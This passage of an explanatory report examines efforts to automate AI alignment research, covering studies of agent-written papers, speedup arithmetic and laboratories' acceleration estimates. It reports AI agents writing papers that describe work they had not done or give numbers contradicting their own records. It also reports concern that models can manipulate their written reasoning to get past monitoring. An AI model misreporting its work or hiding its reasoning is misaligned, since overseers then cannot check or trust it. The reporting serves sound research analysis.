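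The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems the human reviewers later raised. The agents added caveats and ran extra checks in response, but neither started again with a different approach, even though both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The AI reviewers' accuracy is uncertain because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right to reject them.

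Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. The topics were general AI research, although the question about personas is relevant to alignment. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclosed this. When the team gave the question about tables to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, but it used up its credit in just over two days. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) called the findings tentative in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and planned to test more papers and newer models.

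Stronger models have since attempted a similar task in other sciences. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents, including ones running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote all 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

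The newer models did better on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. A paper failed if it missed a single item. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, so a different grader needs to confirm its lead.

### Why the score matters

In Anthropic's studies, the agents could get a numerical score after every attempt, and most attempts took no more than a couple of hours. An agent that cannot tell which of its ideas is promising can try 150 of them and keep the best. Anthropic suggested that trying so many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense experienced researchers have of what is likely to work.

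This does not work when the result is a paper. The agent has to decide whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because the experiment was too small, and whether a finding is worth reporting. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly at these decisions. The decisions also resemble what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, so developers may struggle to train agents to make them better.

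A clear goal is not enough by itself. Lee and colleagues gave their agents the full list of conditions in advance, and the agents still failed. They had to check their own work against the list, and they were too lenient. An external score that the agent cannot dispute seems to help, but none of the studies tested this directly, and they differed in other ways. For example, writing a paper fit for a leading conference is a higher standard than beating a baseline, and agents cannot make hundreds of quick attempts at it.

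The same distinction helps explain why human guidance mattered in some experiments but not in others. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. People had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the scoring, so the idea affected only where the search began. In the weak-to-strong study, vague but different starting directions kept the agents from all trying the same thing. Without them, the agents nearly tripled the human PGR of 0.23 but fell well short of 0.97. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

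Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when agents had to create the benchmark themselves. An agent working alone produced a test that was too easy to be of much use, with its own underlying model scoring 90 out of 100. A one-sentence suggestion from a person led to a different test, on which the model scored 84. With detailed instructions and a selection of source material, the score fell to 44, and the test still passed the AI judges' quality checks. Only one run had no guidance, and the source material may account for some of the improvement. But specific advice also helped an agent that had stalled halfway through building another test. After a person gave it three instructions on constructing the tasks, the model scored 64 on the finished test, compared with 88 when the agent continued alone.

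## How much faster research could go, and what laboratories report

Leike hoped that automated researchers would do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". In *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, McAleese calculated what share of the research would have to be automated for that to happen. He used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for calculating how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. However fast that part becomes, the time taken by the rest limits the overall speedup.

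### The arithmetic of automation

Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks, each of which takes a person an hour. If AI does 90 of them instantly, people still need ten hours for the others, so the project goes ten times faster. In general, if AI instantly does a share p of the work:

greatest speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 99% makes it 100 times faster, and automating 99.9% makes it 1,000 times faster. These are upper limits because AI also takes time. Suppose a project has 100 one-hour tasks and AI does 90 of them. If AI works ten times faster than a human, its tasks take nine hours on top of the ten hours of human work, and the project goes about five times faster, rather than the ten times faster it would go if AI worked instantly.

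A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so doing a thousand years of research in a week requires a speed-up of about 52,000 times. AI would have to do about 99.998% of the work, and an even larger share for the "thousands" of years Leike spoke of. At a 52,000-fold speed-up, people could spend only about seven seconds on a paper that represents 100 hours of human work, so they would have to leave almost all of the checking to AI as well.

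McAleese thought a more modest arrangement was more realistic, in which AI would write complete papers, including experiments and graphs, and people would evaluate them. If a paper takes a person 100 hours to write and one hour to check, research goes 100 times faster, and nearly two years of work gets done every week.

That figure assumes that checking a paper takes one hour. If a review takes ten hours, the speed-up falls to 10. If a review takes one hour but only one paper in three is sound, reviewers spend three hours on each usable paper and the speed-up is about 33. If reviews take ten hours and only one paper in three is sound, it is about 3. Leike's estimates of how long NeurIPS papers take to write and review would give a speed-up of more than 80. But conference reviewers usually trust that the authors ran the experiments they describe. Lee and colleagues found that AI agents often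 describe work they have not done, so checking AI-written papers could take much longer.

McAleese's calculation also leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose one paper in three is sound, and reviewers approve every sound paper along with a tenth of the unsound ones. One in six approved papers would then be unsound, but the calculation would still count it as progress. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of failure because later research would build on the unsound papers.

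Experiments also take computing time, however fast the researchers think. Leike told Filan that a large pretraining run usually takes a few months. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how labor and computing power limit each other:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With this formula, 100 times as much labor and the same computing power would produce only about 13 times as much progress. The exponents are assumptions, and the loss could be smaller for the alignment research that needs little computing power. But it could easily be larger than the loss from an extra hour of reviewing.

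### What the companies have measured

McAleese guessed that AI weaker than AGI would do little more than double researchers' productivity. By late 2026 there was evidence from inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare with his guess. All of that evidence concerns AI research in general, and it includes no estimate of progress on alignment.

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

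By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, they ran for less time in total than the staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI counted only how long the agents ran, which includes any time they spent producing nothing useful.

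OpenAI also reported that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Agents were therefore mostly doing the engineering work that Leike had expected the industry to automate anyway, while people still decided what to investigate. In line with Amdahl's law, OpenAI did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

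Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organization METR, considered the case where work other than coding is the bottleneck. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double both their output and the amount of code they write. Some of the extra code is therefore probably for things that engineers would once have skipped. Kwa's colleagues did not all agree with his modeling.

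Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work are not reliable either. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the sample size and partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

METR then obtained much better evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

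The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

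Tadepalli disputed the 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but companies also need computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli argued that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power. After allowing for this, he estimated AI's share at less than half. He was reasoning from the company's incentives, and the effects of AI and added computing power are hard to separate. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too.

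In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

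Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met if progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google's AI research. Google was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Here the term covers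 AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it usually suggests AI that builds them itself. The two statements could both be true if AI speeds up some steps while slower ones still limit overall progress, or if its help offsets the growing difficulty of research.

McAleese's guess of a doubling has therefore held up fairly well, at least for research that companies can measure. It is less clear that he was right about the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But he noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this finding is.

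There is much less evidence about alignment research. Anthropic's index measures what models can do, so it could have risen just as fast if alignment research had made no progress. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Capabilities research gets the same tools

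McAleese wanted to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. He saw two ways an automated alignment researcher could do the opposite. Building it might require a team to make AI more capable, although he thought this mattered less if the team used the best models already available. Other people could also use the finished system for capabilities research, which requires many of the same skills.

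McAleese had suggested keeping the system away from those people, but the companies do not intend to. OpenAI wants the automated researcher it plans for 2028 to advance both deep learning and alignment, and argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher. It acknowledged that it cannot assume safety progress will keep up.

Leike replied to this worry that alignment would gain more from automation because fewer people work on it. Whether he is right depends on how companies divide computing power between alignment and capabilities research, which METR was unable to check. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, a field with a twentieth of the researchers still does a twentieth of the work. But suppose a company has 20 alignment researchers and 400 capabilities researchers, and gives each group 1,000 agents that are each as productive as a person. The alignment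 group's workforce then grows 51-fold and the capabilities group's only 3.5-fold. If the company instead divides the agents in proportion to staff, both workforces grow by the same factor.

Companies also find new uses for computing power quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on its newest model, Astra, and the computing power used for that model's reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used more computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. A company that wants alignment research to benefit would probably have to reserve computing power for it.

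Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay published on the same day as OpenAI's figures that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Developers monitor agents partly by reading the reasoning the agents write as they work. Kahn reported that Pachocki worries this is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

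Pachocki therefore expected confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck. In McAleese's calculation, the hour of checking would get longer as the agents improve. Pachocki hoped that companies would voluntarily slow down until they had agreed on safety standards. Yet he also thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need for defensive systems. Kahn called this argument circular, and it is the same chicken-and-egg problem that McAleese started with.

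### What became of OpenAI's team

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to reserve 20% of its computing power for alignment, but its superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving the company, and Leike resigned within a day. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

Leike explained his resignation in posts on X on 17 May. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which fits Fortune's report that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had spread the pledge over four years, so it could in principle have provided most of the computing power later, but by then the team no longer existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's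 chief executive, replied that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it.

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to continue working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Two years later he co-wrote the company's study of Claude agents working on weak-to-strong supervision. The research program therefore continued after the team ended, at a company where AI is also speeding up capabilities research.

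The 14% chance of success that McAleese took from Manifold dates from August 2023, when OpenAI's team was a month old. The team's four-year period runs until July 2027, but the team has not existed for most of it. Traders had to allow for OpenAI abandoning the project as well as for the idea failing. The team's end is a reason to doubt that a company will keep such a promise for four years, but it is little evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work.
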